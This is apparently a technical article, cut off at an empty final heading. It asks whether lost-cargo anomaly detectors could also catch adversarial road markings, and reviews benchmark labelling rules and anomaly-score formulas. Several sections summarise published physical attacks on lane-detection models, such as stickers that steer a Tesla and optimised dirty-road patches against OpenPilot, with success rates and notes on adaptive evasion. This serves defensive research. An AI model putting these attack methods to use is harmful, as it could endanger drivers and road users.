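# Using road anomaly segmentation to detect adversarial markings on the road

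## Lost cargo, adversarial markings and the idea of one detector for both

Anomaly segmentation marks the pixels of an image that show something outside the classes a vision model knows. Most research on it concerns driving, and the standard example is lost cargo, such as a crate that has fallen off a truck and lies in the lane. An adversarial marking is paint, a sticker or a printed sheet that lies flat on the road and is designed to mislead a car's perception software. The software's training covered neither hazard, so one detector might be able to find both. That depends on how the detector computes its anomaly scores and how much freedom an attacker has in drawing the marking.

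### A fixed list of classes

Semantic segmentation assigns one class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of an image. Developers fix the list of classes before training. In driving research they usually take the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with hand-drawn labels. For each pixel the network outputs one number per class, the logit, which is higher the better the pixel fits that class. A function named softmax then turns the 19 logits z₁ to z₁₉ into probabilities:

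pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₉)]

The pixel receives the class with the highest probability.

Softmax has no output for "none of these". Its probabilities always add up to 1, and they depend only on the differences between logits, so a class can get a high probability even when the pixel fits it poorly. With three classes, a pixel with the logits 6, 2 and 1 gets a probability of about 98% for the first class. A pixel with the logits 1, −3 and −4 gets the same 98%, although it fits every class much worse. A crate can therefore get a high probability for "car" or "road" merely because it fits the other classes even less. Zhao, Li and Guo (2025) describe this overconfidence on unfamiliar objects as an unacceptable safety risk for automated driving in their survey of the field, *From Pixel to Mask*.

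*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) names lost cargo, wildlife and road debris as things a vehicle has to react to even if its training images never contained them. The first dataset for small obstacles on the road, from 2016, is called Lost and Found. Researchers call data in-distribution if they resemble what a model was trained on and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they do not. An anomaly detector gives every pixel an anomaly score, which is higher the less well the pixel fits the known classes, and flags the pixels whose score exceeds a threshold.

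Papers define "anomaly" and "OOD" differently, which matters for markings. Shoeb and colleagues reserve "anomaly" for an odd example of a known class, such as an unusual type of vehicle, and use "OOD" for objects of an entirely unknown class. Many other papers use the two terms interchangeably. A crate is OOD in either usage, but strangely stained asphalt is still asphalt, so under Shoeb and colleagues' definitions it would be an anomaly and not OOD.

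### False lane lines on a Tesla

Automated lane centering keeps a car in the middle of its lane while a human driver supervises. It relies on a lane model, the network that locates the lane lines in the camera image, so anyone who can alter the model's output can steer the car. The Chinese company Tencent's Keen Security Lab tried this on a Tesla Model S and published the result in March 2019 in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*.

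Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to stop Tesla's lane model from detecting a real lane line. Patches around the line worked, but only when they were so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The lab suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and half-hidden lines, which made it good at finding faint ones. The team therefore tried adding a faint fake line instead. A few small stickers on the ground at an intersection were enough to lead the car, in its self-steering mode, into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so.

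*Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021), from the same lab and two universities, describes a procedure for finding markings that make the car detect a fake lane. The researchers intercepted the camera image inside the car's computer, added candidate markings to it and read the resulting lane image, without knowing how the network worked. A search algorithm then looked for markings that were hard for a person to see but still produced a clear lane. The best ones were long and very narrow, averaging 2 cm by 93 cm across five scenes. On real ground, a single white sticker 1 cm wide and 1.5 m long was enough to create a fake lane. In the driving test, at a crossroads where the real lines stop, the markings caused the car to move 5.1 m sideways into the oncoming lane at an average speed above 40 km/h.

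Jing and colleagues attribute this to over-sensitivity, because the lane model accepted markings that no driver would take for a lane. But their demonstration used only one car, with 2018 software, at a place where no real line conflicted with the false one.

### The dirty road patch

Tesla's objection about the driver shaped the next attack, which had to succeed before a driver could react. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020; published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021) defines success as making the car drift 0.735 m on a highway or 0.285 m on a local road, enough to cross the lane boundary, in less than 2.5 seconds, a common figure for average driver reaction time.

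The attack targets roads with intact lane lines, where lane centering is supposed to work. The attacker fully knows the victim's lane-centering software, either because it is open source or because they bought or rented the same car and reverse-engineered it. The marking is a dirty road patch, a printed adhesive sheet that looks like a stained road repair. People dressed as road workers could lay it at night.

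Several rules keep the patch inconspicuous:

- The base colour is that of asphalt, and the pattern may only lighten it, in shades of grey.
- The pattern must stay darker than the real lane lines.
- Where the patch covers a lane line, the attacker redraws the line exactly as it was.
- Only a set share of the pixels may change, 50% in the main tests.

Within these rules, an optimizer looks for the pattern that bends the car's path most. One misread frame shifts the car by at most 0.3 mm at 45 mph, because the car limits how fast its steering can turn. So the patch has to work on many frames in a row, and each frame depends on where the earlier ones have sent the car. Sato and colleagues handle this with one recorded drive over the target road. They convert each frame to a bird's-eye view, insert the patch, run the lane-centering software on the result and feed its steering command into a simple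 model of the car's motion. Then they shift and rotate the next frame to match the car's new position.

The steering computation has no usable gradient, so the optimizer works on the slope of the planned driving path, summed over all its points and all frames. A penalty term with weight λ keeps the pattern faint. After each step, the procedure adjusts the patch to meet the constraints, and it stops once the simulated car has drifted far enough.

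Sato and colleagues attacked the December 2019 lane model of OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can add to many ordinary cars. They took 40 ten-second clips of real driving, half on highways and half on local roads, and attacked each once to the left and once to the right, making 80 scenarios. The patches were 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long. The attacks succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios at the strictest setting of λ and in all of them at the two looser settings. The car took about 0.9 seconds on average to drift out of its lane. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than a quarter would have taken over the driving before the attack took effect, even with the most conspicuous patches.

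These figures come from real footage with the patch inserted by computer. In a separate test, a printed patch on a 1:12 paper road made the software output a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, compared with the 23.4° the design predicted and 0.9° to the right without the patch. In a driving simulator, the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck from each of 18 starting positions. With a real Toyota Camry at about 28 mph, Sato and colleagues fed the recorded attack directly into the lane model's output, and the car struck cardboard boxes beside the lane in all 10 runs without the automatic emergency brake engaging. Nobody in these experiments drove a full-size car over a full-size printed patch, and OpenPilot was the only production system tested.

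### What later tests found

Drawn lines worked less well than patches in the same paper. Over a 12 m stretch of road with real lane lines, the best straight white line found by exhaustive search worked in 2.5% of scenarios, against 66% for a patch of that length. Even at 36 m, the line worked in only 54%.

Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, got different results with four research models, which each represent lanes differently. They connected each model to OpenPilot's steering and simulated 40 highway scenarios. The patch attack used full access to the model, while the line attack relied only on trying lines and observing the output.

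| Lane model | How it represents a lane | Drift from the human driver's path, no attack | Dirty road patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | Straight guide line plus sideways offsets | 20% | 98% | 95% |
| SCNN | Lane or not, for every pixel | 30% | 98% | 70% |
| UltraFast | One lane point per image row | 25% | 90% | 93% |
| PolyLaneNet | Fitted curve | 5% | 78% | 48% |

The last two columns give the share of scenarios in which the attack moved the car more than 0.735 m to either side within 2.5 seconds. The third column gives reason for caution about the others, since three of the models strayed that far from the human driver's path in at least a fifth of the clips with nothing on the road. Still, a plain line worked against most of the models, and it is far easier to put down than a 36 m sheet. Lines tuned on one model could also work on another. Those that Sato and Chen tuned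 on LaneATT worked on PolyLaneNet in 90% of scenarios, more often than lines tuned on PolyLaneNet itself.

Some harmful patterns occur without an attacker. In *LanEvil* (2024), a simulator test of lane detection under misleading road scenes, ordinary road damage made OpenPilot drift more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 seconds for 92% of the frames. Others consist only of light or shadow. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists shadows and lanes projected from a drone, along with tyre marks, among the known ways to mislead lane detection.

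It is less certain how often this would cause a crash today. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran a newer OpenPilot in simulation and added back the usual protections. Without them, every run with a steering attack ended in an accident. Emergency braking, limits on the commands and a driver with a 2.5-second reaction time prevented at most 53% of those accidents, while a driver who reacted within one second prevented 78% alone. However, the test assumes that the patch works, because Chen and colleagues wrote its effect directly into the network's output.

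That assumption needs checking for each new system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that defeated a single component more than 70% of the time had no effect on the complete driving system. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the current openpilot as a large vision encoder that feeds a path-planning network. The 2020 attack targeted a much smaller model that traced lane lines, so the old success rates can't be assumed to apply to openpilot now. The current system may well still be sensitive to surface patterns, since it also plans from camera images.

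### Why reuse a detector for lost cargo

The obvious defenses have worked poorly or been expensive. Sato and colleagues tried five ways of filtering the camera image before it reaches the lane model, including compression, blurring and added noise. When a filter was mild enough not to disrupt normal driving, the attack still succeeded in 99 to 100% of scenarios. Laser scanners or detailed maps could cross-check the lane, but driver-assistance systems of that generation generally had neither. Jing and colleagues proposed rejecting lines that are too small to be real, or adding adversarial markings to the training images, but both require the defender to know roughly what the attack looks like.

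An anomaly detector needs no examples of the attack because it learns what normal street scenes look like and scores departures from them. Some detectors also train on cut-out pictures of unrelated objects, a technique called outlier exposure, but these show things like animals and furniture, never road paint. If such a detector also responded to adversarial markings, a car that already used it to detect lost cargo would be protected against an attack its makers had not foreseen.

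There is also a case for running anomaly detection on a separate network from lane detection. In the Camry test, the lane departure warning did not go off because it relied on the lane model that the attack had corrupted. A separate anomaly detector would not inherit that error. Carmakers do not always separate these networks, though. Tencent Keen Security Lab found that Tesla used one large network with many outputs for its major vision tasks, including lane detection. An anomaly score computed from such shared layers might shift along with the lane output, and nobody can predict whether it would rise or fall.

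The idea depends partly on whether the detector can detect a flat marking at all. A crate has height, a distinct outline and no matching class on the list, whereas a dirty road patch is flat, mostly the colour of asphalt, and arguably labelled correctly as "road". The rules that make the patch inconspicuous to drivers also make it look more like ordinary road. It may still stand out, because it covers more than 100 square metres with an irregular pattern that an optimizer chose for its effect on a network, without regard to what real stains look like.

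The other question is whether an attacker could design a marking that the detector misses. The optimization that produces the patch already balances steering the car against keeping the patch faint, and an attacker with a copy of the detector could also minimize its anomaly score. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack. Each added constraint makes it harder to find a pattern that still steers the car, and only an experiment can show whether an attacker could still find one. No published study appears to have run a lost-cargo detector on road patches aimed at a lane model, so the evidence on both questions has to come from related experiments.

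## What the benchmarks label as an anomaly

Researchers compare anomaly detectors on benchmarks, sets of driving images in which people have outlined the anomalous objects by hand. A detector gains points for flagging the outlined pixels and loses them for flagging others. Developers therefore have a reason to build detectors that react to an odd road marking if it is labelled as an anomaly, and to suppress that reaction if it is labelled as ordinary road. Adversarial markings do not appear in any of the published labelling rules, so their label has to follow from the rules on paint, flat objects and strange-looking asphalt.

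### Painted markings count as road

Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 16 datasets in *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* and found that most follow a rule they call "Cityscapes as normality". Anything that fits one of the 19 Cityscapes classes is normal, and any other object is an anomaly. Whether a marking is labeled an anomaly therefore depends first on how Cityscapes defines the road class.

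*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran et al., 2016) defines road as "horizontal surfaces on which cars usually drive, including road markings". A painted line does not end the road, so a bicycle lane separated from the cars only by paint is still road. Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* groups road with sidewalks, parking areas and rail tracks as "flat" classes.

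Cityscapes labels lane lines, arrows and crossings as road, so a network trained on it learns to do the same. When the network labels a false lane line as road, that label is correct, because semantic segmentation does not distinguish genuine lines from misleading ones. It is correct even when the same line has caused an error in the lane model.

Cordts and colleagues do not mention stickers or sheets lying on the road. They give some other thin things the label of the surface they are on. Plants attached to a building are labeled as building, and very small patches of grass are labeled as the ground they grow on. By analogy, a sticker glued to asphalt would be labeled as road, and so would an adhesive dirty road patch. A loose sheet could instead be labeled "dynamic", which covers movable objects that may be gone the next day, such as luggage or chairs. "Dynamic" is one of the void labels,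 which lie outside the 19 classes. Cordts and colleagues excluded void pixels from training in their own experiments.

### Lost and Found leaves out flat objects

The first dataset for lost cargo instead used danger to the car as its criterion. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) recorded 112 sequences with a stereo camera in 13 street settings, with 37 types of obstacle on the road, including a wooden pallet and a soccer ball. Every tenth frame, 2,104 in all, has fine outlines for the obstacles and a coarse outline for the free road.

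They treated objects lower than 5 cm as non-hazardous and left them out of the results. For this reason, a flat piece of wood in one of their example images has a separate label. The label file for the dataset, DHBW Stuttgart's *Cityscapes labels*, has 42 numbered object labels, seven of which share a training code with the background. The file does not name the objects, but these seven are probably the "random non-hazards" that Bogdoll and colleagues list among the dataset's categories.

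A painted line in these images is labelled as free road. A printed sheet a millimetre or so thick would at most be labelled a non-hazardous object, and the results would not include it. In the object-level test, Pinggera and colleagues counted a detection as a false alarm if more than half of it overlapped the free road, so flagging a painted marking would have counted as a false alarm.

Pinggera and colleagues also discuss an earlier detector that learned what road looks like and treated every deviating patch as a possible hazard. They consider it a weakness that this detector, which had no depth information, also reacted to harmless flat objects. Their own method avoids this by using the two camera images to find surfaces that rise from the road. To detect adversarial markings, however, a defender would want a detector that reacts to flat objects, and a method based on height should miss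 a flat marking by design.

### Fishyscapes and the problem of pasted objects

Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, returned to the Cityscapes classes as the criterion. Their benchmark has three parts:

- **Static** consists of Cityscapes images with objects pasted in from a general photo collection. The objects come only from classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as cats, sofas and aeroplanes. There are 30 public images and 1,000 hidden test images.
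- **Web** works the same way with objects from the internet. The team planned a new version every three months, so that developers could not tune their detectors to a fixed set of objects.
- **Lost and Found** takes 100 public and 275 hidden images from the earlier dataset and gives them new labels.

The original labels covered only obstacles and road, which are easy to tell apart, so Blum and colleagues labelled the whole image with three categories: anomalous objects, background (anything that belongs to a Cityscapes class) and void (everything else). They also removed the sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes contains both. Cityscapes includes painted markings in its road class, so they are background, and a detector that flags them produces a false positive.

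Pasting objects into photographs is easy, but a detector can find a pasted cat by traces of the editing, such as a hard edge or unusual noise, without having learned that cats are unfamiliar on roads. Blum and colleagues reduce these traces by softening edges and adapting brightness and colour. They also add synthetic fog to the backgrounds of some images, so that nobody can find the object by comparing the picture with the Cityscapes original. According to Bogdoll and colleagues, the benchmark also includes pasted objects of known classes, which a detector should not flag. The Lost and Found part shows whether results on pasted objects carry over to real photographs.

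Any test of a detector on adversarial markings would need similar checks. If a lost-cargo detector flagged the dirty road patch in Sato and colleagues' edited footage, it might be reacting to traces of the editing. The test would also have to include harmless road repairs inserted by the same procedure, and preferably photographs of printed patches on real roads.

### SegmentMeIfYouCan: unknown class or undrivable surface

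*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis et al., 2021) treats finding unfamiliar objects and finding obstacles as separate tasks, each with its own dataset, because an unfamiliar object isn't always in the way and a familiar one can be.

RoadAnomaly21 contains 100 photographs from the internet with 26 types of anomalous object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, which may appear anywhere in the picture. Regions are again labelled anomalous if they do not clearly fit any of the 19 Cityscapes classes. Ambiguous cases are labelled void, for example when the scene looks very different from Cityscapes. Chan and colleagues state that a car in a new colour is not an anomaly, since it is still a car, which is the opposite of Shoeb and colleagues' usage. By the same reasoning, asphalt with a strange pattern is also normal.

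RoadObstacle21 contains 327 images of roads in Switzerland and Germany, with 31 types of obstacle such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Its labels depend on whether a car can drive over an area, and everything outside the road is void. The label "not obstacle" covers all drivable area, and Chan and colleagues explicitly include "regions on the road, which visually differ from the rest of the road". A painted pattern therefore counts as normal, as do stains, repairs and wet patches.

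The next sentence of the same policy supports the opposite label for a printed sheet. It counts every object visually enclosed by the drivable area as an obstacle, with no minimum height, and a sheet lying on the road fits that definition. An annotator could defend either label, and would in practice decide by how the sheet looks in the photograph. A bright poster lying in the lane looks like an object, while a dirty road patch looks like a repair. At least three people reviewed every image in the benchmark, but a good disguise would fool all of them, so a better-disguised sheet is more likely to be labeled "not obstacle".

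### Newer datasets

Later work has mostly kept these rules. *OoDIS* (2024) adds labels for individual objects to the images of SegmentMeIfYouCan and the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, so tests can count objects individually. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) classifies the established anomaly segmentation datasets under anomalies due to semantic category, meaning that an object is unusual because of its class.

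The ISSU dataset comes closest to labelling the road surface itself. In *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues collected images from Indian roads, including 980 still test images and 1,140 test frames from video. They label an object outside the 19 classes as an anomaly if it lies on the road or within 2 m of it. Their examples include tyres, animals and rope, as well as deep potholes, holes dug for road maintenance, and piles of stones, mud and sand. The potholes, holes and piles are conditions of the road as much as objects on it, but they all change the shape of the surface and could damage a car that drives into them. Paint and stickers are not among the examples. Banners are labelled void because they are so common on Indian roads that the team did not consider them anomalous.

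Road maintenance datasets do label surface damage, but as a known class. *iWatchRoad* (2025) provides more than 7,000 dashcam frames from India with boxes around potholes. A network trained on these frames learns to detect potholes but isn't trained to flag unknown patterns.

Two recent datasets add lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. In one of them, *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) define anomalies as objects that may endanger the car and its passengers, and count road infrastructure as normal. They score a detector only on objects with more than five laser points.

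Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 12,661 frames for *DriveOSS* in clear weather, rain, snow and darkness. They define anomalies as unknown physical obstacles that pose a collision or navigation risk. A marking that steers a car into the next lane poses a navigation risk but is not a physical obstacle, and the paper lists lane markings as part of the drivable surface. The anomalies include wooden boards and fallen signs, so the kind of flat wood that Pinggera and colleagues left out can count here. A printed sheet is less likely to count, because the annotators separated objects from the ground with filters that remove the ground plane, which would also remove a sheet lying flat.

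The table shows how each rule applies to paint, a box, a sticker and a sheet on the road. The entries for paint and the box follow from the written rules, but those for the sticker and the sheet are inferences, since no rule mentions them by name.

| Rule | Paint | Thin glued sticker | Printed sheet | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes classes | Road | Road | Road if glued down, void if loose | Void |
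| Lost and Found | Free road | Free road, or too flat to count | Too flat to count | Obstacle, if at least 5 cm high |
| Fishyscapes | Normal | Normal | Normal if it passes for road, otherwise anomaly | Anomaly |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Normal | Normal | Normal if it passes for road, otherwise anomaly or void | Anomaly |
| RoadObstacle21 | Not obstacle | Not obstacle | Either: odd-looking road or enclosed object | Obstacle |
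| ISSU | Normal | Normal | Unclear | Anomaly |
| STU and DriveOSS | Normal | Normal | Probably normal, since it has no height | Anomaly |

Paint is labeled normal in every row. The sheet's label is uncertain in most rows, and where it depends on appearance, the attacker can influence the label by changing how the sheet looks.

### How a flagged marking affects the score

Chan and colleagues define the usual measures from three counts at a score threshold δ: true positives (TP, anomalous pixels that the detector flags), false positives (FP, normal pixels that it flags) and false negatives (FN, anomalous pixels that it misses).

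precision(δ) = TP / (TP + FP)

recall(δ) = TP / (TP + FN)

A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP), which Chan and colleagues call AuPRC, is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall for all thresholds:

AP = ∫ precision d(recall)

The other common measure is the false positive rate at 95% recall:

FPR95 = flagged normal pixels / all normal pixels, at the threshold where recall is 95%

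Blum and colleagues rank methods by AP because anomalous pixels are rare. In RoadObstacle21, obstacles make up 0.12% of all pixels and normal road 39.08%. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the obstacle pixels and wrongly flags 1% of the road. Its FPR95 is only 1%, but its precision is 0.114 / (0.114 + 0.391), or about 23%, so more than three quarters of the pixels it flags are road.

The two measures can also rank detectors differently. In Chan and colleagues' tests on RoadObstacle21, a method that redraws the road and looks for differences had an AP of 52.6%, against 15.7% for a simple baseline that uses the highest softmax probability. But its FPR95 was worse, at 47.1% against 16.6%, because it ranked most obstacle pixels well and a minority very badly.

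Both measures count pixels, so large objects dominate them. Chan and colleagues therefore add measures that count components, meaning connected groups of pixels. Their default procedure picks the threshold with the best balance of pixel precision and recall. It then deletes predicted regions smaller than 500 pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and smaller than 50 pixels in RoadObstacle21. For each labelled anomaly k, let P be all predicted regions that touch it and A the pixels of all other labelled anomalies. The adjusted intersection over union is

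sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|

where the bars stand for the number of pixels. Removing A means that a detector loses nothing if one predicted region covers two neighbouring objects. For each predicted region p, let G be the labelled anomalies that touch it. The positive predictive value is the share of the region that is correct:

PPV(p) = |p ∩ G| / |p|

A labelled anomaly counts as found (TP) if its sIoU is above a limit τ and as missed (FN) if not. A predicted region is a false alarm (FP) if its PPV is τ or less. The component score is

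F1(τ) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP)

and Chan and colleagues average it over limits from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05.

A small example shows how a marking affects these numbers. Suppose an image has 100,000 road pixels, of which a crate covers 400 and a stained repair covers 6,000. One detector flags 380 pixels of the crate and 20 road pixels along its edge. A second detector flags the same pixels and the entire repair, which is "not obstacle" under the RoadObstacle21 policy.

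| Measure | Flags the crate only | Flags the crate and the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 380 / 400 = 95% | 380 / 6,400 = 6% |
| FPR95 | 20 / 99,600 = 0.02% | 6,020 / 99,600 = 6% |
| sIoU of the crate | 380 / 420 = 90% | 90% |
| PPV of the crate region | 380 / 400 = 95% | 95% |
| PPV of the repair region | none predicted | 0 / 6,000 = 0% |
| F1 | 2 / (2 + 0 + 0) = 1 | 2 / (2 + 0 + 1) = 0.67 |

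The component score drops by a third, as it would for any single false alarm. The pixel measures get much worse because the repair is 15 times as large as the crate.

AP also depends on the order of the scores. If every pixel of the repair scores higher than the crate, any threshold that detects the crate also flags the whole repair, and AP falls to about 3%. If the repair scores lower than the crate, AP barely changes. A detector can therefore have a high AP in a published table and still react somewhat to markings, as long as it gives lost cargo higher scores.

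Real adversarial markings are either very large or very small in the image. The Lost and Found camera has a focal length of 2,300 pixels and takes images of 2048 by 1024 pixels. If it sits 1.2 m above the road, the longest of Sato and colleagues' patches fills about 8% of the image when it begins 10 m ahead. The average obstacle in RoadObstacle21 fills 0.1%. Flagging such a patch in a benchmark image would severely worsen a detector's pixel scores for that image. Jing and colleagues' narrow white sticker covers only about 11 pixels from 20 m away. The default procedure for RoadObstacle21 would delete a detection of that size, and Laskar and colleagues ignore anomalies smaller than 7 by 7 pixels.

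Penalizing detectors for flagging road markings makes sense for everyday driving, because cars constantly pass arrows, repairs and oil stains, and a detector that flagged each of them would be useless. However, the benchmarks contain only ordinary markings. A detector that flags adversarial patterns but ignores ordinary paint would get the same score as one that ignores all markings, so a carmaker cannot use the leaderboard to distinguish them.

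## Anomaly scores taken from the segmentation network itself

A car that already runs a segmentation network can get anomaly scores from it with little extra computation. For each pixel, the network computes a few hundred numbers, called features, and its last layer combines them into logits, one per class. A detector can compute its score from either the logits or the features. The choice matters for adversarial markings because a marking that the network confidently labels as road has normal-looking logits, but its features may still differ from those of ordinary asphalt. Developers can also retrain the network on examples of unfamiliar objects. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sorts detectors by whether the network is frozen or can be retrained, and by whether training includes such examples, which is known as outlier exposure.

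### Scores from the logits

The standard baseline is one minus the highest softmax probability:

s = 1 − max pᵢ

It is close to 0 when one class clearly wins and rises when several classes compete. Entropy measures the same kind of doubt but takes all the probabilities into account:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₁₉ log p₁₉)

With natural logarithms it runs from 0, for complete certainty, to log 19 ≈ 2.94, when all 19 classes are equally likely.

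Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, but two other scores keep it:

maximum logit: s = −max zᵢ

energy: E = −log [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₉)]

The energy score and the negated maximum logit are both high when no class fits a pixel well. Pixels with logits (6, 2, 1) and (1, −3, −4) have the same softmax probabilities, but their energies are −6.02 and −1.02. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) calls the maximum logit a strong baseline for semantic segmentation.

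A network with three classes (road, sidewalk and car) can show how a marking affects the scores. The logits below are invented for illustration and represent a pixel of plain road, a pixel of an odd marking that the network still classifies as road, and a pixel of lost cargo.

| Pixel | Logits (road, sidewalk, car) | One minus maximum softmax | Entropy | Maximum logit score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
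| Plain road | 9, 2, 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | −9 | −9.00 |
| Marking read as road | 8, 2, 1 | 0.003 | 0.025 | −8 | −8.00 |
| Cargo | 3, 2.5, 2 | 0.49 | 1.02 | −3 | −3.68 |

For the cargo, the exponentials of the logits are 20.1, 12.2 and 7.4, which add up to 39.7. Road therefore gets a probability of 20.1 / 39.7, or 51%, and the score is 0.49. A threshold of 0.1 would flag the cargo and neither of the other pixels. To flag the marking, a developer would have to set the threshold below 0.003, which would also flag many harmless pixels. The score stays low as long as the segmentation network assigns road a high probability, even though the marking may look bizarre to a person and may be steering the lane model into the next lane.

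The maximum logit and the energy do a little better than the softmax score. On both scales the marking is about a sixth of the way from plain road to cargo or slightly more, compared with less than a hundredth for the softmax score. Whether a detector can use this depends on how much the logits of ordinary road vary. If they usually lie between 7 and 11, a marking at 8 is within the normal range. Standardized max logits accounts for this variation by subtracting the average maximum logit of the predicted class and dividing by its standard deviation. With an average of 9, the marking would be 2.5 standard deviations below normal if the standard deviation were 0.4, but well within the usual range if it were 1.5.

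Standardizing the logits has had mixed results, so statistics from one set of roads evidently do not always suit another. *Self-Supervised Likelihood Estimation with Energy Guidance for Anomaly Segmentation in Urban Scenes* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists an AP of 31% for standardized logits and 2% for the maximum softmax score on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes. On the 30 public validation images of the RoadObstacle21 track, however, *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports 19% for standardized logits and 43% for maximum softmax.

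Scores that measure uncertainty have a more basic problem. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, point out that a network is uncertain about pixels near the decision boundary between two classes, and that an anomaly need not be near one. Ordinary pixels that are hard to classify often are. Entropy therefore tends to be high along the edges of objects. A marking that runs onto the kerb could score high there, because the network is uncertain whether the pixels are road or sidewalk, and low in the middle of the lane.

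Tu and colleagues pasted the same patch of normal pixels into different places in a street image and computed the entropy each time. The entropy inside the patch changed with its surroundings, because a segmentation network uses the context of a pixel as well as the pixel itself. When a marking is surrounded by asphalt, the network is likely to label it as road, so context may help an adversarial marking escape detection. Because the score depends on context, a score measured for a printed pattern on a test track may also not hold at an intersection.

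Running the network several times does not remove the problem. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network on each run and measures how much the predictions disagree. An ensemble measures the disagreement between several separately trained networks. If every run or network classifies the marking as road, there is no disagreement to measure.

### Scores from the features

A feature-based score asks whether a pixel's features resemble those of the training images, whatever class the network assigns. The Mahalanobis distance is the classic version. For each class c, the developers compute the mean μ of the features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features spread and how they vary together. The score of a pixel with features h is its distance to the nearest class:

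s = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The inverse covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where normal pixels hardly vary.

Suppose that a pixel has only two features and that the logit for road equals the first. Road pixels in the training images have a mean of (9, 0), with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 and no correlation. The odd marking has the features (8, 3). Its road logit is 8, as in the table, so the softmax score barely notices it. Its squared distance from normal road is

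(−1 / 1)² + (3 / 0.5)² = 1 + 36 = 37

while the average for ordinary road pixels is 2. The second feature gives the marking away, and the logits contain no trace of it.

In a real network, the last layer might map 256 features linearly to 19 logits. A pixel's features can then change along at least 237 independent directions without changing any logit. A strange pattern on the road may well shift the features along one of these directions, and then only a feature-based score could detect it.

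An anomaly score based on the segmentation network's features would not detect every marking. The road class includes painted markings, so a false lane line made from a plain white sticker, as in the Tesla tests, probably falls within the normal range of road features. The irregular grey pattern of a dirty road patch is more likely to be detected. Features also have a coarser resolution than the image, so a sticker one centimetre wide may hardly affect them.

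Blum and colleagues replaced the assumption of one bell-shaped cloud per class with a learned density. They trained a normalizing flow, an invertible network g that turns the features into values with a standard normal distribution. The density of a pixel's features then follows from

log p(h) = log N(g(h); 0, I) + log |det(∂g/∂h)|

where N is the standard normal density and the second term corrects for the way g stretches or compresses space. The anomaly score is −log p(h), so rare features score high. A simpler alternative compares each pixel with its nearest neighbours among the stored training features. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) describes a later detector of this kind. Blum and colleagues found it costly, since every test image requires thousands of searches through the stored features.

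These scores respond to more than unknown objects. The best version of Blum and colleagues' density score reached an AP of 79% on the March 2019 edition of Fishyscapes Web. For the June edition, Blum and colleagues blended the pasted objects into the photographs more carefully, and the AP fell to 42%. The maximum softmax score stayed at 18% both times, so the new objects were probably not harder in general. The density score had partly detected the look of the pasting. On the real photographs of Lost and Found, the density score reached only 4%. Blum and colleagues conclude that feature-based methods are sensitive to visual appearance. That sensitivity is useful for detecting a strange pattern on asphalt, but wet asphalt and unfamiliar paving also raise the scores.

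Combining the two kinds of score can help. Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026), in *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, add the energy to a geometric score. They first find the directions P in which normal features vary most, and then compute how much of a pixel's deviation from the mean lies in those directions:

NECO = ‖P(h − μ)‖ / ‖h − μ‖

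A ratio near 1 is normal. In the two-feature example, where normal road varies mainly along the first axis, the marking has a ratio of 1/√10, or about 0.32. This geometric score misses anomalies that stay close to the usual directions but produce weak logits, and the energy score can detect some of those. Zhang and colleagues rescale both scores, weight the geometric score at 0.6 and the energy score at 0.4, and reverse the sign so that anomalies score high.

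They tested the combined score on a small subset of MUAD, a driving dataset with labelled unknown objects, and measured the probability that a random anomalous pixel outscores a random normal one. This probability was 0.854 for the combined score, 0.828 for geometry alone and 0.817 for energy alone. The entropy of an ensemble reached 0.812, but it still did better when the detector had to catch nearly every anomalous pixel. The gain is modest, but a combined score would cover both a marking that weakens the road logit and one that changes only the features.

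### Outlier exposure

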